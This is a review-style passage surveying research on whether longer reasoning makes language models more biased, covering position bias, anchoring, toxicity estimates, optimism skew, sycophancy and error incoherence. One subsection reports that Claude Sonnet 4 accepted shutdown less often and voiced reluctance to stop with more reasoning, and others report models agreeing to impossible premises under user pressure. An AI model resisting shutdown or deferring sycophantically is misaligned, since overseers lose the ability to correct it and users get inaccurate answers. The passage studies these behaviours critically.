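The evidence linking reasoning to more bias concerns an answer's position. According to its summary, *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) calculated a Position Bias Score for 13 configurations of reasoning models, and longer reasoning went with a higher score in 12 of them. The partial correlations, which measure the association between two quantities after adjusting for something else related to both, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41.

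Squaring these figures shows that length accounts for between about 1% and 17% of the remaining variation in position bias, so most of the variation has other sources, even in the configuration with the strongest link. The agreement between configurations is more persuasive than the size of any one correlation, but configurations that share a set of questions could also share a confounding factor.

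Question difficulty is an obvious factor that could affect both length and bias. Suppose a model writes 300 tokens on easy questions and favours the first option by 2 points, and writes 900 tokens on hard questions and favours it by 30 points. Length would predict bias very well over the whole set, even if making the model write more or less on a given question had no effect on its bias.

Other research suggests that the effect of a chain's length depends on the question's difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the accuracy of short and long chains on easy, partly solvable and very hard questions. Length made little difference on the easy questions, where accuracy stayed high, or on the very hard ones, where it stayed low. On the partly solvable questions, accuracy was highest when a chain was about as long as the model's usual correct chain, or slightly shorter, and fell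 when chains were shorter or longer than that. Using exhaustive reordering, Tamba found that position bias is also easiest to see on questions of middling difficulty. Unusually long chains may therefore go with errors on the same questions where a preference for a position can decide the answer.

Adjusting for difficulty may not be enough, because difficulty and indecision are different. A model might answer half the questions correctly in each of two sets, but be certain of every answer in the first set and hesitate between two options on every question in the second. It is likely to write long chains and choose based on the order of the options only in the second set. Adjusting for accuracy would not remove that link between length and bias.

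Indecision lengthens reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the preliminary guess that a reasoning model forms as soon as it reads a question. They estimated this guess by making the model answer directly, then measured how far it differed from the answers the model reached by reasoning. On a character-counting task in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 557 tokens on the lower-conflict half of the cases and 736 on the higher-conflict half. Increases ranged from 21% to 42% across models and tasks, and two interventions support the view that the conflict causes the extra length. A preference can also lengthen reasoning when the question itself isn't difficult. Betley and colleagues found that models reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the unwelcome side of a bet.

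Near-ties between the options also increase position bias. *Judging the Judges* covers more than 150,000 evaluations in which 15 language models compared other models' answers. Position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the prompt's parts. A close comparison could therefore lead to both a long chain of reasoning and a choice based on position, without either causing the other.

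The length of a reasoning chain may still predict bias independently of overthinking. *BiasTrace* (2026) examined socially biased answers from Qwen3 models and labelled the chains that showed excessive deliberation. These averaged 885 tokens, compared with 378 for the rest. When a statistical model included both the label and the length, each still predicted biased answers. But the label is a rough measure of deliberation, so length may partly reflect deliberation that the label missed. The findings also concern stereotypes, which differ from a preference for the first option.

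### Resuming a chain from a later point

*More Thinking, More Bias* also includes an experiment that resumes reasoning from later and later points in a chain. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) used a similar but simpler method, cutting chains off after each sentence and asking for an answer immediately. If including more of the chain no longer changed the answer, the model had probably reached its conclusion before writing the rest.

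Resuming a chain has an advantage over a correlation across questions, because an early and a late restart can come from the same chain on the same question. If the late restarts end on the favoured position more often, differences in question difficulty can't explain it.

A late restart gives the model a longer chain, but also more of its own earlier text, which may already favour an option. Suppose a chain begins to argue for option A after 400 tokens. A restart at 200 tokens comes before that argument, whereas a restart at 600 tokens includes 200 tokens of it. The late restart will produce A more often even if further reasoning adds no bias. An increase in bias at later restarts would therefore show that the earlier text carries the bias forward, but not that a longer chain creates it.

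The comparison also has to use the same chains at every restart point. Short chains have no late restart points, so an average over the remaining chains would increasingly reflect the difficult or undecided questions that produced long chains.

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) offers a parallel from fairness tests on pairs of prompts that should get the same answer. As reasoning continued, the model became more confident in whichever answer it was already approaching. The gap between the two prompts in a pair therefore stayed near zero when both were moving towards the same answer, and grew towards its maximum when they were moving towards opposite answers. The paper sorted the pairs by their final answers, which guarantees part of this pattern, since a pair that ends in disagreement must have a large gap at the end. The same explanation is still plausible for position bias. If reasoning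 mostly strengthens an early preference, longer reasoning will increase position bias on questions where that preference came from position, and reduce it on questions where it came from the evidence.

A more direct test would assign small and large reasoning budgets at random to the same questions, list the options in every order, and compare the signed scores. Any difference in the average score would come from the budget.

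### Where reasoning makes position matter less

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* provides the most favourable evidence. It varied the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions and of the relevant document in a long prompt. It first tested models with their reasoning mode off, both when they answered directly and when they were given the instruction "Let's think step by step". For some of the models tested in English, the table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst accuracy across the four answer positions.

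| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The step-by-step instruction greatly reduced the largest gaps, but it had no effect on GPT-5.2's gap, and DeepSeek-V3.2's gap was larger with it. The instruction was also less reliable in languages other than English. With it, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-30B had a gap of 27.5 points in Japanese, compared with 3.4 in English.

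The work describes models with a trained reasoning mode as "nearly immune to position bias", but this claim is based on only two models from one developer. Turning the mode on made DeepSeek-V3.2 more even across answer positions. DeepSeek-V4 was already almost even, so it had little bias left to reduce, and its accuracy fell somewhat with the mode on.

For the document test, the researchers gave the models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. Most models did better when it was near the beginning or the end than in the middle. The performance of both DeepSeek models varied less between positions with reasoning on. But even with reasoning off, their gaps between positions in English were only 2.1 and 2.7 points, which could be largely chance with 500 questions at each position.

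DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning on 65 questions. In 38.4% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in another 27.7% it had missed the most relevant one. The remaining third had no clear explanation. Reasoning seems to have helped by making the model compare the documents, which would improve its answers regardless of where the right document appeared.

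Reasoning does not remove every effect of position in long prompts. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) moved the reasoning task itself, rather than a document containing a fact, and found that recent models still lost accuracy when the task was in the middle of the prompt. According to *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025), position mainly changes a model's output wording when the model only has to retrieve something, but in reasoning tasks it can also change the chain of thought, which may then lead to a wrong answer.

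### Choices with no correct answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% and 20%. Neither is correct, because the choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept, so reasoning is less able to settle it.

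In the main tests, the twelve models had to choose with a single token, such as "A" or "B". All were risk-averse, and they almost always rejected an option that was worse on both measures. But changing an option's position in the list could change how strongly a model preferred it. One of the tests on which the models did worst offered the same portfolio under different labels, so any preference had to come from the label or the position.

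The instability changed the models' actual choices only when the options were close in value.

Buchanan and Foster prompted four open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to reason before choosing. The position bias grew in some cases and changed direction in others. A score that measures only the size of the bias could miss a change in direction. These models were small and reasoned because they were instructed to, so the result is weak evidence about large models trained to reason. It shows, however, that adding a chain of thought does not always fix position bias.

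Writing multiple-choice questions is another task with no correct position for the answer, since a good question can have its answer at A, B, C or D. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models put the correct answer in some positions more often than others. Versions trained to reason spread the answers slightly more evenly than their ordinary counterparts, but still showed a substantial bias.

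This may explain why the findings differ. When a model answers a factual question or searches through documents, reasoning can produce evidence that outweighs the effect of position. But two portfolios with different risks may remain almost tied however long the model considers them, and the subject matter of a new exam question doesn't determine which letter should be correct.

The disagreement also comes partly from the measures, since two accurate measures can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and is undecided on 30 of them, where it writes very long chains and always picks the first option. It gets those 30 right only when the correct answer is first, so the accuracy gap between positions is only 3 points and the model looks nearly immune to position bias. But a bias score calculated for each question would be at its maximum on those 30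 questions, which have the longest chains, so the score would correlate with chain length.

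## How judgements change with more reasoning

If reasoning itself pushed a model's judgements in some direction, a larger reasoning budget should shift them further in that direction. Researchers have looked for such shifts in decision problems from psychology, counting puzzles, questions about being switched off, and estimates of what other people think. Some judgements shift as reasoning increases, but the direction usually depends on the model or the task.

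### Set budgets and self-chosen lengths

A chain of thought may be long because an experimenter asked for a long one, or because the model wrote more than usual without being asked to. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. To set the length, they put a token budget and a phrase such as "think harder" in the prompt, or used the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's o-series models. To study unprompted variation in length, they mentioned no budget, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

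Ranking answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, which complicated the link between length and position bias, but it doesn't show that length causes errors. A model that makes an early mistake may write more trying to resolve the resulting contradiction, so the error may cause the length. A preference can also lengthen reasoning, and Betley and colleagues found longer reasoning after an unwelcome first estimate. A fixed reasoning budget avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses it before the model reads the question.

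The model may not follow the budget, however. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested several ceilings and recorded the average number of reasoning tokens that each model used:

| Model | No reasoning requested | Ceiling of 1,024 | Ceiling of 4,096 | Ceiling of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| Qwen3 (thinking version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |
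| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |

The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's token ceilings into an effort level, and the model did almost the same amount of reasoning under all three ceilings. Anyone who recorded only the ceilings would have thought it did up to eight times as much reasoning under one as under another. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79% of calls.

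### Biases known from human psychology

Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to quick, intuitive judgement, which careful thought can correct. Kraishan tested whether reasoning corrects them in language models, using 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a control version and a version with a feature that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options, ten times per version, and each scenario received a signed score:

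*s* = *k*(*μ*ₜ − *μ*꜀) / (*n* − 1)

Here *μ*ₜ and *μ*꜀ are the average answers to the altered and control versions, and *n* is the number of options. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people typically show. If an irrelevant high number raises the average answer from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is +0.2.

Kraishan compared reasoning models from four families with non-reasoning counterparts. For GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning off. The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 larger in absolute value, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. This isn't reliable evidence that reasoning makes the biases worse, but it is better evidence that reasoning doesn't help much, because the interval excludes average reductions of more than 0.010, which is small compared with typical scores of 0.24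 to 0.30.

The size of the biases also did not reliably fall in any model as it used more tokens. The average signed score shifted in two models, by −0.006 per doubling of tokens in Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.010 in GPT-5.1. Haiku's trend implies a total shift of about −0.055 from no reasoning to 620 tokens, or roughly half a point on an 11-point scale. GPT-5.1's trend effectively compares reasoning off with reasoning on, because the model used about the same number of tokens at every ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed no reliable shift, and Qwen3's estimate was positive. The evidence for the two shifts is modest, because Kraishan tested eight such trends.

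Most of the scores were negative to begin with, meaning the models leaned the opposite way from people. Anchoring was the exception, averaging +0.163 with a positive score in all seven models. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses, averaged −0.336. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) also had negative averages in every model, but five scenarios each were too few to establish a general reversal. Availability, the tendency to judge events by how easily examples come to mind, was close to zero.

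A negative score need not mean bad judgement. The most negative average, −0.586, was for loss aversion, the human tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Kraishan points out that someone who maximised the expected payoff would also score negatively on these choices. If so, zero is the wrong neutral point for those scenarios, and part of the "reversal" may be sound reasoning about money.

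Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, which had not happened with more reasoning. The average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result was just short of statistical significance.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does worse

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests, so they built their own tasks. The results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

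In one task, the prompt says that the user has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. With irrelevant probabilities, the models were almost perfect when they reasoned little or not at all. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, whether or not the experimenters set the length. When DeepSeek-R1 chose its own reasoning length, its accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% on its shortest chains of reasoning to 30% on its longest. It showed no such fall when the experimenters set a reasoning budget, so its errors may have come from whatever made it write a long chain rather than from the length itself.

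OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractors but had trouble when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. One prompt described the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. In the tests with set budgets, o3 did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues infer that o3 was applying a memorised solution when it recognised the puzzle.

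The change of direction was clearer in a task about predicting students' grades. The real grades had a correlation of 0.73 with hours of study and almost no relationship with sleep. As Claude Opus 4 went from no reasoning to the largest reasoning budget, the correlation between its predictions and study hours fell from 0.43 to 0.22, while the correlation with sleep rose from 0.30 to 0.57. More reasoning moved the model towards a plausible but mistaken theory of what makes students succeed. Including 16 examples of real students in the prompt largely fixed this, keeping the correlation between its predictions and study hours at 0.84 or above at every budget.

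The last of these tasks used logic puzzles in which many clues together determine who sits where. Accuracy again declined more consistently with reasoning length when the models chose that length themselves. With set budgets, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while o3's mostly varied within the margin of error. The longest self-chosen chains contained many abandoned hypotheses and repeated doubts about earlier deductions, as one would expect if models reason for longer when they are stuck.

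Gema and colleagues list five failure modes that appear with longer reasoning: distraction in Claude models, reliance on familiar problem types in OpenAI models, a shift towards misleading features, loss of focus in deduction, and stronger expression of worrying traits such as self-preservation. The drops in accuracy on the counting and logic tasks are not necessarily directional biases.

### Answers about being switched off

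The self-preservation result comes from multiple-choice questions about shutdown. In one, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must say whether it is okay with that. Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget and counted the answers in which the model agreed to be switched off.

| Model | Accepting answers, less reasoning | Accepting answers, more reasoning |
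|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 71–72% | about 71–72% |

Only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline on this task. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having any preference about its own survival. With a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing, but usually discussed shutdown in practical terms, such as whether the system was still useful. With 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop interacting with people and helping them, and questioned whether the feeling was real or simulated.

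In short answers, the model may repeat a denial it learned in training, which longer reasoning overrides. Alternatively, the extra length may lead the model to write introspectively and then pick the option that matches what it has written. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would establish that Sonnet 4 would resist a real shutdown.

Gema and colleagues ran 15 safety-related tasks on nine models and found mostly weak or noisy trends. They concentrated on this task because its trend was clear, so the result needs to be read with caution. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest Claude models among them are Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Kraishan's experiment included the later Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 but had no questions about shutdown. The 13-point fall is therefore a finding about Sonnet 4, and newer models may not move the same way.

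### Criterion drift

Reasoning can also change the question a model answers. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then compared the estimates with ratings from members of each group. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning did not reliably improve its estimates and sometimes made them much worse, especially for non-binary people.

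Amin and colleagues call the main cause "criterion drift", in which the model stops estimating how people would react and starts deciding whether the comment meets a definition of toxicity. In their example, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target of a comment containing the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic. 89% of them did, apparently because of the comment's general hostility.

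In the models examined, this change lowered the estimates, but whether that improved accuracy depended on a model's starting estimate. On average, non-binary raters found the comments toxic 63% of the time. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's average estimate was 79%, so lowering it reduced the error. Qwen3 32B started at 61% and GPT-5.4 nano at 59%, both already below the raters' average, so lowering their estimates increased the error. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would show that reasoning helped Qwen3 8B and harmed the other two, but not that it lowered the estimates of all three.

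The evidence for the mechanism comes from a preliminary reading of the models' chains of thought. The prompt may also have encouraged the drift, because it defined five kinds of toxic language and five levels of toxicity, which gave the model rules to apply. Repeating the test without the definitions would show how much they contributed. Comparing reasoning off with reasoning on also does not show that the estimates keep falling as the reasoning budget grows.

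One test varied reasoning effort and measured how well a model could predict which comments women and men would judge differently. GPT-5.1's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the real differences at medium effort and 0.20 at high effort. This drop fits criterion drift, since a fixed rule gives the same verdict whoever is reading the comment. However, the test used only 120 comments, so the gap could be due to chance.

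### Forecasts of success and failure

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. The two should add up to 100%, and the score is the difference:

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

A positive skew counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with skews from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. When the scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it and the skew was zero.

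The skew is a good test of consistency but a poor test of optimism. A model that gives an even bet an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure is optimistic, yet its skew is zero. A model that adds five points to the probability of whatever event it is asked about has a skew of +10, even if it favours neither outcome. Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown for six models, from a smaller pilot, shows this problem. The last column gives a single chance of success, which is the average of P(success) and 100 − P(failure).

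| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Combined chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic, although both gave failure a higher average probability than success. On the combined figure, Pro 3.1 is slightly more pessimistic than Sonnet 4.6, which counts as pessimistic, and all six models are within about five points of each other. Cho and Koshiyama also classify GPT-5.4-mini as optimistic, although they recognise that it overstates both outcomes. A safer reading of the main result is that 14 models tend to overestimate the probability of whichever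 outcome they are asked about, which is closer to a bias towards "yes" than to optimism, and two tend to underestimate it.

The sign of the skew also depends on the question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, the skew was between +16 and +42 when the models rated the significance of opportunities and risks. It was between −13 and −69 for six of the seven when they rated how strongly they would recommend a course of action and its alternative.

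Post-training can increase or reduce the skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared pairs of versions of the same model, one from before post-training and one from after, and found that the skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs.

The experiments varied the prompt, the temperature, the language and the person described, but not the amount of reasoning. The prompt asked for one or two sentences of explanation, which the response format put after the probability. The results therefore can't show whether more reasoning would increase or reduce the skew.

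### Agreeing to solve impossible problems

Mathematics offers a firmer test of agreement, because a contradictory problem has no solution. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* describes a way to generate many such problems. GPT-5.2 at its High reasoning setting went along with the false task in 36.03% of cases. Excluding cases beyond the model's competence raises the figure to 70.24%. If the model had not gone along with the task in any of the excluded cases, they made up about half of the total, so the choice of denominator matters greatly.

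Every problem in this test is impossible, so every error consists of accepting the user's premise. A model that called every problem impossible would get a perfect score, so the test also needs solvable problems. A result at one reasoning setting can't show the effect of more reasoning. The paper reports that training on preferences between answers increased the failures, which suggests that approval of helpful-looking answers contributes to them.

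Other research compares reasoning with no reasoning more directly, using sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) put a hint towards a particular answer in the prompt and measured how often models chose it with and without a chain of thought. The hint always favoured an answer that the model had not chosen by itself, so that ordinary errors were not counted as sycophancy. The paper concludes in its subtitle that reasoning "mitigates (yet masks)" sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from three laboratories and found that both drifted towards agreement to a similar extent under pressure. Giving in lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Reasoning may help a model to dismiss a single hint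 but not to withstand continued pressure, although the two papers differ in too many ways to settle this.

### Overthinking and stereotypes

*BiasTrace* found that socially biased answers came with longer reasoning chains. It also shows why letting a model choose how long to reason and giving it a set budget can seem to have opposite effects. Its questions come from a test in which the context often doesn't say which of two people did something, so the right answer is "unknown". Any error on these questions means picking one of the two people, and an unbiased model's errors would pick the stereotypical person about half the time. For most combinations of model and prompt, between 48% and 83% of errors did so, which means some showed no bias and others a strong one. Errors on these questions were rare, at 2.28% or less.

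A second model labelled a reasoning chain as overthinking if it showed excessive doubt, for instance by returning to the same options more than three times. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, overthinking was the strongest predictor of a stereotypical wrong answer among the reasoning behaviours examined. Such answers made up 0.72% of all answers, but about 30% when overthinking occurred with an assumption or outside knowledge about a social group. Group assumptions alone predicted biased answers only when the context was ambiguous.

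The extra deliberation may not have caused the bias, since being drawn to a stereotypical answer could itself make a model go back and forth. When the experimenters raised the effort setting of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, from low to medium, stereotypical answers generally made up a smaller share of its errors. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other, but the second is a reason not to predict the effect of a larger reasoning budget from a link between bias and the length a model chose itself.

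### Which directions the models share

The most widely shared directions of bias do not depend on extra reasoning. Anchoring was positive in all seven of Kraishan's models, with and without reasoning, and the framing effect was negative in all of them. Criterion drift is the best candidate for a shared effect of reasoning, since it lowered toxicity estimates in models from both Qwen and OpenAI. But the task probably determines the direction of this effect, because the same mechanism could raise the estimates if the definition of toxicity were stricter than the raters' own.

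The other changes vary by model. More reasoning made Sonnet 4 less accepting of shutdown and o3 slightly more accepting. On a counting task, it distracted Opus 4 but left o3 fairly steady. This pattern fits better with the view that extra reasoning gives more weight to a model's existing tendencies or to cues in the task. It would be hard to explain if reasoning inherently favoured agreement, optimism or self-preservation.

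## Whether errors become more systematic or more scattered

A model that gets a question wrong may make the same mistake on every attempt or a different one each time. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Hägele and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines which kind of error dominates as models reason for longer and grow larger. Its experiments date from the summer of 2025. The title comes from a 2023 theory by one of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic, that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that their behaviour fits a single goal less well.

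### Repeated and varied mistakes on one question

In symbols, the study's measure, introduced earlier, is

error = squared bias + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a model answers a four-option question ten times and picks the correct option, A, twice. We can write each answer as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The Brier score, one measure of error, adds up the squared differences between an answer's numbers and those of the correct answer. It is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so with eight wrong answers out of ten, the model's average error is 1.6.

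If all eight wrong answers are B, the model's average answer is (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance from that average to the correct answer, which is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. The remaining 0.32 is variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.20. If the wrong answers split 3, 3 and 2, the average answer is (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2), which is closer to the correct one, and the error-incoherence rises to 0.46.

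| Answers to one question | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 8 wrong in the same way | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 2 right, wrong answers split 3, 3 and 2 | 1.60 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 8 right, 2 wrong in the same way | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Blind guesses, spread evenly over the options | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of ten and answers B the other two times has an error-incoherence of 0.80, although it made the same mistake both times. If a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy on that question. A high value can therefore mean that the model is sometimes right and otherwise repeats one mistake. Blind guessing scores only 0.50, because the average guess is far from the correct answer.

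Hägele and colleagues' main multiple-choice results use a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probability distributions and penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If every answer is a single letter, their formula gives 0.25 for the eight identical mistakes and 0.84 for the 3–3–2 split. The commercial models instead gave a probability for each option, so the two measures probably differ less for them. Both measures showed similar trends, but whether errors are "mostly variance" can depend on which one is used.

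### Models and tasks

The reasoning models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. They answered questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of example questions in the prompt.

The models also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, where the error depended on which automated tests each attempt failed. They also answered multiple-choice questions about safety matters such as being switched off, where the target was the answer the test's creators labelled as aligned. On one question, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and rejecting disconnection on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because its variance was among the highest. A version without answer options had no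 target for measuring bias, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning.

### Longer chains

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence was higher in groups of questions where a model's reasoning was longer on average. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. The slope of this increase differed between models, but on GPQA it was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size.

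To control for difficulty, the researchers also split the answers to each question at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

That still doesn't show that extra reasoning scatters the errors. Suppose a question has a tempting wrong argument for B. Attempts that find this argument stop early, while those that miss it continue and reach various answers. Of 15 short attempts, 5 are right and 10 answer B. Of 15 long ones, 5 are right, 4 answer B, 3 answer C and 3 answer D. Accuracy is one third in both halves, but error-incoherence on the Brier measure is 0.33 in the short half and 0.55 in the long half. The halves differ because of which attempts stopped early, not because length made any attempt more erratic. Some questions may also have only one answer with a plausible short argument, but several with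 plausible long ones.

Setting the reasoning budget is a better test of cause. Raising the budget on GPQA slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct themselves, but their one check, which counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, was inconclusive. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and was associated with higher error-incoherence on MMLU.

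Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran a related experiment with tighter control, switching reasoning on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. Each version answered each of the 1,171 problems eight times. Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match, which is 1 for the eight identical mistakes in the example above and 0.25 for the 3–3–2 split.

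This probability was higher with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons, which covered five benchmarks and two model sizes. On the hardest subset of GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 in the larger. Many of the individual differences were too imprecise to be convincing on their own, so the evidence is that all ten were in the same direction. Reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, but the probability was still higher with reasoning when the comparison was limited to problems that both versions got wrong at least twice. This was true in all nine comparisons with enough such problems. A preference for an answer's position can't explain the whole effect, because three of the benchmarks are mathematics tests without answer options.

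The two studies are compatible because Althoubi looks only at wrong answers, whereas error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers. A model with eight right answers and two identical wrong ones scores 1 on Althoubi's measure and 0.80 on error-incoherence. Althoubi also cites research in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied, so the effect may reverse at extreme lengths. Still, neither turning reasoning on nor raising the reasoning budget within an ordinary range generally made errors more scattered. Much of the scatter in long chains probably comes from whatever made the model write a long chain.

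### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions.

Faulty answer keys may contribute to the fall on easy questions. The decomposition assumes that the key has no errors. If it has a few, a strong model will give the correct answer every time and be marked wrong, which counts as bias. These cases will make up a larger share of the measured error as real mistakes disappear.

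The clearest effect of model size came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network received its current position and predicted the next move. In the test, it made 2,048 consecutive moves from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, squared bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

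The networks always chose their most likely output, however, so running one twice from the same point would give the same path. The variance in this experiment must therefore come from differences between starting points. A network with a consistent fault in one region of the surface would add to that variance.

The researchers also include Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, in which five people ranked 60 AI models, living things, famous people and organisations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. The survey is evidence about people's impressions, and it had only eleven participants.

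The blog post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* calls the headline claim about larger models "basically false", because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments. The survey and the artificial task both show a clear link between capability and incoherence, and only the language model results are mixed. He takes the results to show that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence. That narrower claim seems right, but the survey and the artificial task are the least like a reasoning model answering the same question repeatedly, so they are weak evidence that incoherence generally increases with size.

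### Newer models

No replication on newer models seems to have been published as of October 2026. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of questions about mortgage applications, offers some indirect evidence. Each question came with two sets of documents, so the researchers could check whether an error with one set predicted an error with the other.

| Model | Second version wrong after an error on the first | Second version wrong after a success on the first | Ratio |
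|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 7.1% | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 9.9% | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.4% | 28.6% | 3.0 |

*MortarBench* attributes the "overwhelming majority" of errors to false beliefs in the models rather than random variation. The ratios don't establish that, because uneven difficulty can also produce them. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing each of four-fifths of the questions and a 90% chance of failing each of the rest, and its attempts are independent. The ratio would be about 20, even if the model gave a different wrong answer every time. The standard prompt also included an instruction not to think out loud, so the result is weak evidence about long chains of thought.

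### Averaging several answers

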